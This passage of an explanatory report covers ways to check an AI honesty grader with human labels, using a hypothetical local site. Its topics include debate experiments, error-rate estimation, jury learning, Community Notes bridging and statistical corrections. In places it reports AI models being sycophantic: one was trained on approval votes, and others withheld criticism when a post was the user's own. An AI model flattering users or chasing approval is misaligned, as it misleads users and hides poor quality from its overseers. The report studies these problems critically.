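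The user trial gave no warning partly because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company had trained the model to get favorable votes, then took those votes as a sign that the training had worked. Plainspoken could make the same mistake. If it trained its grader on raw disputes, the grader might learn to give high scores to posts whose conclusions local readers like. Readers would then contest fewer scores, and Plainspoken would conclude that the grader had become more accurate.

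### How many complaints are really about honesty?

None of these experiments measured what share of complaints about honesty scores are prompted by dishonest reasoning, but some of them allow a rough guess. Suppose again that 10% of posts are dishonest. If readers were only as accurate as the people in Bond and DePaulo's review, about 12% of their accusations would be right. The judges in the COVID-19 sessions were more accurate, rejecting 37% of the wrong positions and 16% of the right ones. At those rates, about 20% of objections would be right.

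Both figures suggest that most unexplained objections to a controversial post would have a cause other than dishonest reasoning, such as the reader's politics, an honest mistake or poor writing. But neither figure is a forecast. The judges in the COVID-19 sessions were assessing truth, had an adviser that cited sources, and spent about 11 minutes on each claim. People who bother to complain may also have better reasons than people whom a researcher asks for a verdict.

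Reviewers can check an objection that comes with evidence, whatever the reader's politics. But her politics may explain why she looked up the holiday dates for this post and not for a post on the other side, so even accurate complaints could together make one side look more dishonest than the other.

### Letting readers hear the other side

Rahman and colleagues also ran 448 sessions in which two AI debaters argued opposite sides of a claim in front of the judge. This worked better than a single adviser:

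| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven percentage points. The figure for mainstream judges in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points, is larger because it compares their final accuracy after debate with their final accuracy after hearing from a single adviser, who had made them considerably less accurate. For sceptics the same difference was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance.

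Mainstream judges also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often with debate, in 8.6% of all their debate sessions compared with 22.9% of their sessions with a single adviser. The experiment had no group that only took a second look at the claim, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from hearing two sides and how much from having more time and evidence.

Plainspoken could borrow the idea by showing a reader the best reply to her objection before she submits it. For the bus lane, the reply might be that traffic counts from the previous year's holidays showed no similar gain in speed. If she still objects, her complaint is more likely to be about the evidence. The site should also keep her first verdict, because the reply could talk her out of a valid complaint, and the judges were wrong 30% of the time even after debate.

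GPT-4o judged debates more accurately than people did when its instructions included a participant's background and beliefs. It was right after 78.5% of debates in which the debaters knew those beliefs. This is a fair measure of its accuracy on these claims because they had verified answers. But it doesn't justify replacing human readers with simulated ones on questions of honesty, where nobody has verified the answers and a simulated reader may share the grader's mistakes.

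### Asking about quality and agreement separately

The discussion sites LessWrong and the EA Forum let readers vote separately on a comment's overall value and on whether they agree with it. Supporters hope that people will reward useful comments whose conclusions they reject. Sceptics doubt that people can keep the two judgements apart, and some find it unclear what agreeing with a comment means when it makes several claims.

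The sites' own votes could test whether readers separate a comment's value from their agreement with it. If readers nearly always vote the same way on both scales, the second vote has done little to separate the two judgments. If many comments score high on value and low on agreement, readers are distinguishing the two, although they could still be scoring their own side slightly higher.

Plainspoken could avoid some of the ambiguity by asking "Should the town keep the bus lane?" and "Does this post mislead readers?" It could then use the first answer to interpret the second. Suppose that opponents of the lane call 30% of all posts in favour of it misleading, and supporters call 10% of them misleading. If 80 opponents and 20 supporters rate the bus-lane post, the site should expect:

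expected objections = (80 × 0.30) + (20 × 0.10) = 26

If 26 people object, that is the usual number for a post with that conclusion and those readers. If 39 object, something about this post is probably bothering them. But if the supporters' posts really do mislead more often, the method treats their high rate of objections as normal, and the site misses the problem.

Objections from people who dislike the conclusion are still worth keeping. In the COVID-19 sessions, judges whom the adviser had contradicted were 1.9 times as likely to reject its position when it was wrong as when it was right. For judges whom the adviser had agreed with, the ratio was 1.8. The judges it had contradicted objected much more often, but each of their objections was about as informative. The numbers are small, with only 31 rejections by judges who had started on the adviser's side, but they don't support the idea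 that only criticism from one's own side can be trusted.

### Reversing the conclusion

A *flip test* shows whether people are reacting to the reasoning or to the conclusion. Researchers prepare two versions of an argument that reach opposite conclusions but are otherwise as alike as possible, and compare the reactions. Naveed and Fain ran this kind of test on AI models, using 1,591 personal conflicts, each told from both sides. The ordinary version of GPT-5.4-mini told both parties that they weren't at fault in 25% of the conflicts, and the most sycophantic version did so in 63%.

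The first experiment by Cheng and colleagues came close to a flip test on people, since the two AI responses had the same style and opposite verdicts. But the responses also gave different arguments, so participants might have preferred one set of arguments.

Plainspoken could run a stricter test with posts about an invented town. One post, arguing for a new bus lane, would say that buses have run 20% faster since the lane opened, and leave out that it opened as the school holidays began. Another, arguing against the lane, would say that car journeys have taken 20% longer, and leave out that it opened as the holidays ended. The site would also need a version of each that discloses the timing. Each reader would see only one of the four, because someone who saw a pair would guess the purpose of the test.

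The site could then calculate two effects:

honesty effect = share who object when the fact is missing − share who object when the post discloses it

conclusion effect = share who object when they dislike the conclusion − share who object when they like it

The same arithmetic on the first COVID-19 table, with wrong positions in place of misleading posts, gives an effect of about 16 percentage points for being wrong and 23 for contradicting the judge. A good dispute form would make the first effect larger than the second. Plainspoken could try several wordings and keep the one with the largest honesty effect relative to its conclusion effect. "Is an important fact missing, and if so, which?" would probably work better than "Is this post honest?", but the site should test that.

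It wouldn't need an enormous number of readers. Suppose 40% of the 100 readers who dislike a conclusion object to the post, compared with 20% of the 100 who like it. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 100) ≈ 0.063

The 20-point gap is about three times that size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to write posts that are true mirror images. Readers may find it more plausible that a lane delays cars than that it speeds up buses, and would then object to one post more often for reasons unrelated to bias. Plainspoken should therefore repeat the test on several topics before relying on the result.

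## Whose judgement counts when users disagree with one another?

Suppose 60% of the people who oppose the bus lane would call the post about it misleading, as would 30% of those who support it. If 80 opponents and 20 supporters rate the post, 54 of the 100 call it misleading. If 50 of each rate it, 45 do. The majority label changes from "misleading" to "honest" only because the mix of raters changed.

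A majority label also hides how close the vote was. A post that 54 of 100 readers call misleading gets the same label as one that 99 call misleading, so a grader looks equally wrong for calling either one honest.

### When both answers are defensible

Some of the uncertainty is within individual readers. The same reader may think "misleading" is fair if the rubric covers careless omissions and "honest" is fair if it covers only deliberate ones. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this *rating indeterminacy*. If a form accepts only one answer, the reader has to choose, and her choice then looks like a firm verdict.

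Suppose 60 of 100 readers choose "honest" for each of two posts, and the rest choose "misleading". On the first post, all 100 are certain of their answers. On the second, all 100 think either answer is defensible, but 60 lean towards "honest". The recorded votes are identical. But if Plainspoken wants to put a warning on any post that at least half of its readers think could reasonably be called misleading, only the second post needs one. Guerdan and colleagues prove that single-choice votes can't distinguish such cases, however many a site collects, unless the site tells raters what to do when several answers seem right.

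This affects the choice of grader, because people and AI models may resolve the same uncertainty differently. Guerdan and colleagues tested how much it matters:

1. They took 11 rating tasks, such as whether a comment is toxic, for which several people had already rated each item.
2. Eight AI models rated the same items in two formats. In one they chose a single answer, and in the other they listed every answer that could reasonably apply.
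3. The human ratings were all single choices. The researchers therefore tried a range of assumptions about how often a person who chose "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic".
4. Under each assumption, they picked the grader that agreed best with people's single choices. They then checked how well it did on practical jobs, such as deciding which comments to filter out.

Graders picked this way performed up to 30% worse than graders picked by comparing full lists of acceptable answers. On the toxicity task, ranking graders by single choices put Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight, but Mistral Small was the best at matching the filtering decisions that people's full lists implied.

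Step 3 is the weak point, because nobody asked the human raters which answers they would have accepted. The researchers based their range of assumptions on how the AI models behaved, and people may be more or less flexible than the models. One single-choice measure that compares the spread of answers, rather than the most common answer, did nearly as well until the assumed chance of accepting both answers reached 20% to 30%.

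The remedy takes little enough work to be worth using anyway. Plainspoken could add a third option, "it depends how you read the rule", and explain when to choose it. If it already has thousands of single-choice labels, it could ask people both kinds of question about a small sample. In the experiments, 100 such items were enough to recover most of the benefit.

### Estimating each rater's error rates

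Users also disagree because some are more accurate than others. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate raters' error rates and the true labels together, without an answer key. Their procedure guesses the labels, estimates the error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing much.

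Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each rate the same 100 posts, and a majority vote labels 20 of them misleading.

| Rater | Flagged, of the 20 "misleading" posts | Flagged, of the 80 "honest" posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 (90%) | 4 (5%) |
| Ben | 14 (70%) | 16 (20%) |
| Cara | 14 (70%) | 16 (20%) |

Ben and Cara flagged the bus-lane post and Ana didn't, so the majority label is "misleading". To update it, multiply the share of posts with each label by the chance of getting these three votes on such a post:

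misleading: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0098

honest: 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0304

probability that the post is misleading = 0.0098 / (0.0098 + 0.0304) ≈ 24%

After one round, the procedure has overturned a two-to-one majority, because Ana rarely misses a misleading post and the other two raise more false alarms. In the next round, it re-estimates everyone's error rates, counting this post as 0.24 of a misleading post and 0.76 of an honest one.

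Multiplying the chances assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, and a shared bias breaks that assumption. Suppose Ana is right about all 100 posts. Thirty of them are honest posts in favour of the bus lane, and Ben and Cara, who both hate the lane, flag all 30. Of the other 70 posts, 20 are misleading, and all three raters flag exactly those 20. The majority labels 50 posts misleading. Ben and Cara flagged exactly those 50, so the procedure estimates that they never make a mistake. Ana flagged only 20 of the 50, so her estimated sensitivity is 40%. Further rounds change nothing, because the labels already match Ben's and Cara's votes perfectly.

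The only rater who made no mistakes looks the least reliable. More raters wouldn't help if most of them disliked the lane too. The site could detect the problem by including some posts whose correct answers it knows independently of the raters, such as the ones its staff wrote with a deliberate omission.

### Choosing the jury

*Jury learning*, which Gordon, Lam and colleagues proposed in 2022, lets the operator decide whose views to represent by specifying a jury, for example twelve people, six of whom oppose the bus lane. A model fitted to individual raters predicts how each person in a large pool would vote. The software then draws many juries that meet the specification and uses their typical verdict as the label.

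With the percentages from the start of this section, a jury of six opponents and six supporters would cast an average of 6 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.3 = 5.4 votes for "misleading", short of a majority. A jury of nine opponents and three supporters would cast an average of 6.3, just over half. The method doesn't determine which jury is right, but Plainspoken has to choose one and defend that choice. In an open vote, turnout determines the mix of opponents and supporters without anyone noticing.

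The votes are also predictions. If the pool contains few bus drivers, the model has little data for predicting how a driver would vote, and the site should check its predictions against real drivers' votes before counting them as human labels.

### Bridging

*Bridging* favours judgements accepted by people who usually disagree with one another. Its best-known use is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to the public only if it passes a test based on those ratings.

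The test used to be a supermajority, with at least 84% of ratings "helpful". In February 2022, the company replaced it with a formula that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater leniency + note quality + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The software estimates each person's viewpoint from past ratings alone, by finding the values that best reproduce all of them. Two people who keep voting in opposite ways therefore get viewpoints of opposite sign. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) calls the people on either side of zero "camps". A note passes if its quality term is at least 0.40.

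Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, every rater has average leniency, and the camps' viewpoints are +0.5 and −0.5. A one-sided note gets "helpful" from all 90 raters in the first camp and "not helpful" from all 10 in the second. With 90% support, it would have passed the old test. To reproduce the ratings, its terms have to satisfy:

0.2 + quality + 0.5 × note viewpoint = 1

0.2 + quality − 0.5 × note viewpoint = 0

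The solution is a note viewpoint of 1 and a quality of 0.3, so the note fails. A second note gets "helpful" from 75% of the 50 raters in each camp. Its viewpoint is 0 and its quality is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55, so it passes, although the old test would have rejected it. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, when the camps vote differently, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the pattern and leaves little for quality. (The real formula also pulls every term towards zero, which wouldn't change either result here.)

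### How well Community Notes works

The notes that X displays seem mostly accurate, at least on topics with good sources. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% of them entirely accurate. However, Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes, and vaccine claims are easier to check than most political arguments.

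Bridging also appears to choose more informative notes than a supermajority does. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, who worked for Twitter, people who saw a note chosen by bridging were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note, compared with 22% for notes chosen by supermajority. The researchers used that survey to pick their algorithm, which may have inflated the 41% figure. In a later survey, the reduction was 26%.

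An independent comparison in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) was less conclusive. Ten people evaluated 80 notes from before the switch to bridging and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 against 15.5, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Most notes never get a verdict. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) count 1.85 million notes up to January 2025, of which 88.1% had the status "needs more ratings", 7.9% "helpful" and 4.0% "not helpful". Bertani and colleagues cite research showing that a note was displayed on about 13% of the posts for which somebody had written one. Those notes appeared 26 hours after the post on average, whereas half of a post's reposts typically happen within about six hours.

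Coordinated raters are another problem, because a group can try to imitate agreement between camps. Selvam and colleagues simulated accounts that first built up voting records typical of different viewpoints and then all supported one note. The accounts could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median quality over the threshold with fewer than ten such ratings per note, at an estimated cost of about $30 per note. The simulation covered only the core formula, without X's other defences. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes. X has since added a safeguard that recalculates a note's quality using only the ratings X requested from volunteers, and holds the note back if the two results differ too much. The same reasoning favours an audit sample, since a group can't easily get the site to pick its members.

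X may also have made its honest raters less independent. Since September 2022, volunteers have had to earn the right to write notes by casting votes that match the eventual outcome. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing the Auditors* that the share of raters in the smaller camp then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and that the average viewpoint of those who remained moved towards the centre. They interpret this as raters voting for the outcome they expected. Some raters may instead have become less partisan, as bridging was meant to encourage, and Bertani and colleagues found that polarisation had already been falling since March. Even so, the rule gives raters an incentive to conform, which Plainspoken should avoid giving its reviewers.

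Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose votes are predictable after the formula adjusts for their leniency and viewpoint. Raters who consistently dissent would keep their influence, but pure partisans would too, because their votes are the most predictable.

### Notes written by AI

X has accepted notes written by AI since September 2025, but people's ratings still determine which ones it displays. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 X's own AI writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note by a human, and 30% had none by an AI.

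Outside researchers have also found that raters like AI notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, on the right and in between all gave the AI notes better ratings on average. But X displayed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human notes. Li and Bakker think timing distorts that comparison, because X's rules made the AI notes arrive later and they collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for quality (0.21 against 0.18).

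An AI could do similar work on Plainspoken by looking for the missing fact and drafting the objection, and people would decide whether the objection is good. But X trains its AI writer on what people have rated helpful and discards drafts that another model predicts will fail. Selecting for approval in this way would make high approval weaker evidence that the notes are good, as with OpenAI's thumbs-up ratings.

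### Bridging on honesty scores

X's volunteers rate notes on posts rather than the honesty of the posts' authors, and Plainspoken could do the same. A resident could attach a note saying that the lane opened in the first week of the school holidays, with a link to the school calendar, and people from both camps would rate whether the post should have mentioned the timing. Some supporters of the lane might agree that it should have, even if they would never agree that the author was dishonest.

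X doesn't show undecided notes to the public, but on Plainspoken the grader's score is already public and would stand by default if a dispute were undecided. If 88% of disputes ended without a verdict, the site would have to record them as unresolved, because counting them as confirmation of the scores would make the grader look far more accurate than anyone had shown it to be.

Bridging would also reject some objections that are true. Suppose the committee's minutes prove that the author knew about the holidays, but every supporter of the lane rates the note "not helpful" and every opponent rates it "helpful". The note's quality is again 0.3, so it fails. Bridging would also miss an omission that both camps overlook. The minutes should settle what the author knew, and bridging is better suited to questions that no document can answer, such as whether the omission was serious enough to count.

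A small site may not have enough raters for any of this. Wojcik and colleagues used only notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten. If everyone who has rated a note comes from one camp, the note's quality term is an extrapolation to people who haven't rated it. Selvam and colleagues show that in rare cases an extra "not helpful" rating from that camp can raise that term.

The formula might also sort users into the wrong camps. *Two Fault Lines* quotes documentation saying that X uses a single viewpoint scale "to avoid overfitting". In practice, that scale mostly tracks left and right. On Plainspoken, a scale learned from old arguments about taxes might not separate drivers from bus passengers. Two drivers with different views on tax could then agree about the bus lane, and the formula would count this as agreement across a divide.

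### AI graders on questions that divide people

A site might hope that its AI grader will stay neutral when users can't agree. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, using questions on which people have no consensus, such as moral dilemmas and political controversies. Five models released in 2023 and 2024 answered the questions and could choose "neutral". They also judged pairs of short arguments for opposite answers and could choose a tie.

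The models were much less neutral when judging arguments about controversial questions than when answering the questions themselves. When a model compared two arguments, the share of neutral verdicts was 79 to 96 percentage points lower than the share of neutral answers. The gap was 46 to 68 points when the model scored each argument separately from 0 to 10 and identical scores counted as neutral.

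A judge may prefer one argument because it is better, not because the judge favours that side. But in a related test, the researchers had models debate each question, and changing which model argued made little difference to how often a given judge declared a tie. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, whichever model argued, so the rate seems to depend mainly on the judge. Where the researchers had data on people's answers, the judges that took one side most consistently were also the furthest from people's divided opinions.

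Newer models disagree with one another as well. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 200 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, most of which have no agreed answer. Qwen 2.5 7B judged the post's author in the wrong in 58% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. A site that picked one of these models would be choosing whose standard applies.

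The models also withheld between 28% and 46% of their criticisms when the user presented the same post as their own story. Plainspoken should therefore have its grader assess every post as if a third party had written it, even when the author asks for the score.

### Experts, a panel or active users

Experts are the best source of labels when the answer depends on checking something. Wojcik and colleagues cite research in which professional fact-checkers evaluated web pages better than students and historians did, apparently because they were quicker to leave the page and look at other sources. But experts are no better than anyone else at judging how much an author may leave out, and some users won't trust them. Bertani and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which about half of Americans thought fact-checkers were biased, and more Republicans than Democrats thought so.

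A representative panel has a better claim to decide how much an author may leave out, because the standard is supposed to be the community's. It may also be fairly accurate on facts, though the evidence is mixed. In another study that Wojcik and colleagues mention, ratings from small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people predicted whether most fact-checkers would call a headline true. Other studies found that even well-informed members of the public did worse than professionals. A panel also costs money, and its members may know nothing about the bus lane.

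Active users work unpaid and sometimes know things that nobody else does, like the resident who remembered the school holidays, but their votes are a poor sample of users' opinions. Early Community Notes volunteers tended to rate content from the other side of politics rather than their own, according to research that Wojcik and colleagues cite. The myside bias described earlier would make those ratings harsher.

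Plainspoken could use all of them without averaging their votes. Active users would point out possible omissions, a relevant expert would check the facts, and a panel would rate whether the confirmed omissions mislead. If the panel and the expert disagreed about what the council's report says, the expert's finding would stand as long as the report supported it.

### One score or a distribution

If a panel splits 55 to 45 on whether the bus-lane post misleads, the site can publish the split instead of the verdict. It can also test graders against the split. Suppose one grader gives a 100% chance that a panel member will call the post misleading, and another gives 45%. Against the majority label, the first grader is right and the second is wrong. Against the distribution, the squared errors are:

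first grader: (1.00 − 0.55)² ≈ 0.20

second grader: (0.45 − 0.55)² = 0.01

The second grader described the panel's opinion far better. If panel members can tick every answer they find defensible, as Guerdan and colleagues recommend, the same comparison works for each answer. The shares can then add up to more than 100%. For example, 70% might accept "honest" and 60% "misleading".

Publishing a distribution of judgements takes more raters than publishing a single verdict. With 25 panel members who are evenly divided, the standard error of the published share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 25) = 0.10, so a reported 55% could easily be 40% or 70% among the public. Plainspoken should show the number of raters beside the percentage, and should probably not publish a percentage for a post that only six people have rated.

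The site also shouldn't publish distributions of readers' views on questions that have a correct answer. If the council's report gives the 20% figure for one route and 30% of readers believe the figure covers every bus, publishing a 70–30 split would make a settled fact look open. The site should state what the report says, and publish a distribution only on whether the author's wording misled readers about it.

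## How do human labels correct the figures a grader reports?

Suppose Plainspoken wants to publish the share of its posts that mislead readers. Its grader flags 24% of 10,000 posts, but some flags are wrong, and the grader misses some misleading posts. If reviewers label a random sample of the posts, the site can estimate how much these errors distort the 24% and publish a corrected figure, without changing any post's score.

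### Working backwards from the flags

Every flag is either a misleading post that the grader caught or an honest post that it flagged by mistake. So:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the grader flags 24% of posts and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the true rate of misleading posts is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70 = 20%. As a check, if 200 of 1,000 posts mislead, the grader flags 160 of them and 80 of the 800 honest posts, for a total of 240, or 24%.

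Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, which make the same two kinds of error. With these error rates, the share of posts the grader flags is too high when fewer than a third of posts mislead readers and too low when more do. If half of all posts misled readers, the grader would flag only 45%.

The error rates have to come from an audit sample, because adding disputed posts can distort the estimate. Suppose reviewers label 200 random posts and find 40 misleading ones, of which the grader flagged 32, and 160 honest ones, of which it flagged 16. These counts give the rates above, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The staff then add 20 honest posts whose authors successfully disputed a flag. Now 36 of 180 honest posts have wrong flags, so the measured specificity falls to 0.80. The formula then gives 0.04 / 0.60 = 6.7%, a third of the original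 estimate, even though all 20 complaints were justified.

Readers' complaints would push the estimate the other way. If the staff instead added 24 misleading posts that readers had caught and the grader had missed, the measured sensitivity would be 32/64 = 0.50, and the formula would return 35%.

### How uncertain is the corrected figure?

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula to AI graders and add a confidence interval. The interval has to cover three sources of chance: which posts the grader scored, which honest posts people labelled, and which misleading posts people labelled. Leaving out some small adjustments, the standard error is:

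√( F(1 − F)/n + (1 − T)² × C(1 − C)/h + T² × S(1 − S)/d ) / (S + C − 1)

F is the flagged rate among n posts, and T is the corrected rate. C is the specificity, estimated from h honest posts, and S is the sensitivity, estimated from d misleading ones. For Plainspoken (n = 10,000, h = 160, d = 40), the standard error of T is 3.3 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 27%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels, so running the grader on another million posts would barely narrow the interval.

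When a grader is weak, the formula's denominator is small, which magnifies errors in the numerator. For a typical grader in the Singapore study, with a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 96%, the denominator would be 0.21, making any such error nearly five times as large in the result.

Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels between the two classes:

honest labels / misleading labels ≈ (1/F − 1) × √((1 − C)/(1 − S))

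Since nobody knows the error rates in advance, they suggest estimating them from a small pilot, for example ten items of each class. For Plainspoken, the ratio is about 2.2, or 138 honest posts and 62 misleading ones, which gives a standard error of 3.3 points, compared with 3.7 for an even split. But the random sample of 160 and 40 already gave 3.3, so the site would gain nothing. The site also can't tell which posts are misleading until somebody labels them. Finding 62 would take about 310 random labels, and filling the quota from flagged posts instead would make the grader's sensitivity look too high. The rule is more useful to a developer who already has plenty of examples of both classes.

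In simulations where the grader met the formula's assumptions, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw grades almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate where the two kinds of error cancelled out.

Lee and colleagues then tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of answers, and the researchers used 10% of the human votes to estimate its error rates. Across 100 random splits of the data, the correction removed most of the bias in six chatbots' win rates, and the intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate chatbots of similar quality.

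A correction based on few labels can also make a ranking less accurate. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw grades never put the six chatbots in the right order, while the corrected grades did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw order was right in 86% of splits and the corrected order in only 46%. GPT-4.1's errors had hardly affected the ranking, so the correction mostly added noise. When the researchers used 40% of the votes for calibration, the correction helped again, with the corrected order right in 75% of splits and the raw order in 61%.

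Plainspoken has a similar problem. Its reviewers found that 40 of 200 random posts mislead, which gives an estimate of 20% without the grader, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 200) = 2.8 points. The corrected figure had a larger standard error, 3.3 points, so the site would do better to ignore the grader and publish the reviewers' result.

Lee and colleagues worked out that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above roughly 85% for the corrected figure to beat human labels alone. Even when both are 90%, it does so only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven graders they checked on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, another set of chatbot comparisons.

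These corrections treat human verdicts as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree, or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements, and they suggest that subjective questions may need a distribution of verdicts instead. Reviewers judging honesty can also agree and be wrong. If 20% of posts mislead and Plainspoken's reviewers notice only half of them, a perfect correction will give 10%. The site should describe its figure as the share of posts that its reviewers would call misleading.

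### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, usually gets more out of the same labels. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes the approach as accepting that graders are biased and correcting for the bias statistically, where most researchers try to build a better grader. It doesn't need sensitivity or specificity, so it also works for numerical scores:

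estimate = grader's mean over all items + mean of (human score − grader's score) on the labelled items

Suppose Plainspoken scores honesty from 0 to 10. The grader's mean over 10,000 posts is 7.1, and on 200 random posts the reviewers' scores are on average 0.6 lower than the grader's. The corrected estimate of the mean is 7.1 − 0.6 = 6.5.

This helps when the gaps between human and grader vary less than the human scores do. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 2.0, the mean of 200 has a standard error of 2.0/√200 ≈ 0.14. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.5, their mean has a standard error of 1.5/√200 ≈ 0.11. To get the smaller error from human scores alone, the site would need:

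200 × (2.0 / 1.5)² ≈ 356 labels

This ignores the uncertainty in the grader's own mean, which is small with 10,000 posts. The size of the bias doesn't matter. A grader that scored every post exactly three points too high would work perfectly here, because the gap would always be the same.

An erratic grader can make things worse. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 2.5, the 200 labels would do the work of only 128. A tuned version, called PPI++, avoids this by deciding how much to rely on the grader:

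estimate = human mean on the labelled items + w × (grader's mean on all items − grader's mean on the labelled items)

Suppose the reviewers' mean on the 200 posts is 6.4 and the grader's is 7.0. The grader's mean over all posts is 7.1, so the sample seems to contain slightly worse posts than usual. With w = 1, the site adds the full 0.1 difference between the grader's two means to the reviewers' mean and reports 6.5. With w = 0, it ignores the grader and reports 6.4. The best value of w depends on how strongly the reviewers' and grader's scores correlate.

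The method also works for yes-or-no labels. These are the standard errors for Plainspoken's 20% estimate, all using the same 200 labels:

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Error-rate correction | 3.3 |
| Human labels alone | 2.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.5 |
| PPI++ | 2.2 |

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the error-rate correction in large samples. The proof assumes that an item's chance of being labeled doesn't depend on its true status or its grade. This holds when the labels come from a fresh random sample.

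### Can a site reuse old labels?

The error-rate correction has an advantage when the labels are old. Suppose an election raises the share of misleading posts from 20% to 40%, and Plainspoken can't afford a new audit. If the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will now flag 38% of posts. Correcting with the old error rates gives (0.38 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 40%, the true share. Prediction-powered inference would add the old average gap of 20% − 24% = −4 points and give 34%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where their estimate stayed accurate as the true rate moved away from the rate among the labelled items.

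The formula relies on the big assumption that the grader makes errors at the same rates on election posts as on posts about parking. If its sensitivity on election posts falls to 0.60, it will flag 30% of them, and the formula will return 29% when the true figure is 40%. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups that the grader may treat differently, such as short and long texts, and then combining the corrected figures. This requires enough labels in each group.

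The assumption is even riskier when a site compares two groups. Suppose supporters and opponents of the bus lane both mislead readers in 20% of their posts, but the grader's specificity is 0.90 for supporters and 0.80 for opponents. It flags 24% of the supporters' posts and 32% of the opponents'. If Plainspoken applies the supporters' error rates to both groups, it will report 20% for supporters and 31% for opponents, widening the false gap from 8 points to 11.

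Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from a standard benchmark, and two larger models graded the answers. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead, graded by Mistral Large | Graded by Gemma 4 31B |
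|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With the same error rates for both models, the correction put the wrong model further ahead than the raw grades did, and the 95% intervals firmly excluded a tie. The graders were much worse at judging Gemma 3's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, barely better than guessing. When Fiedler used separate error rates for each model, the intervals widened to roughly −64 to +53 points for one grader and −64 to +35 for the other. PPI++ put the right model ahead but made its lead about three times too large.

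Fiedler recommends checking the graders' error rates on each model before sharing labels between them, and making weaker claims when the rates are poor or clearly differ. That check isn't sufficient. On maths questions, the two models were practically tied and the difference in error rates could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen. If Plainspoken wants to publish which side of the bus-lane dispute misleads more, it needs a separate audit sample for each side.

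### Combining complaints with an audit sample

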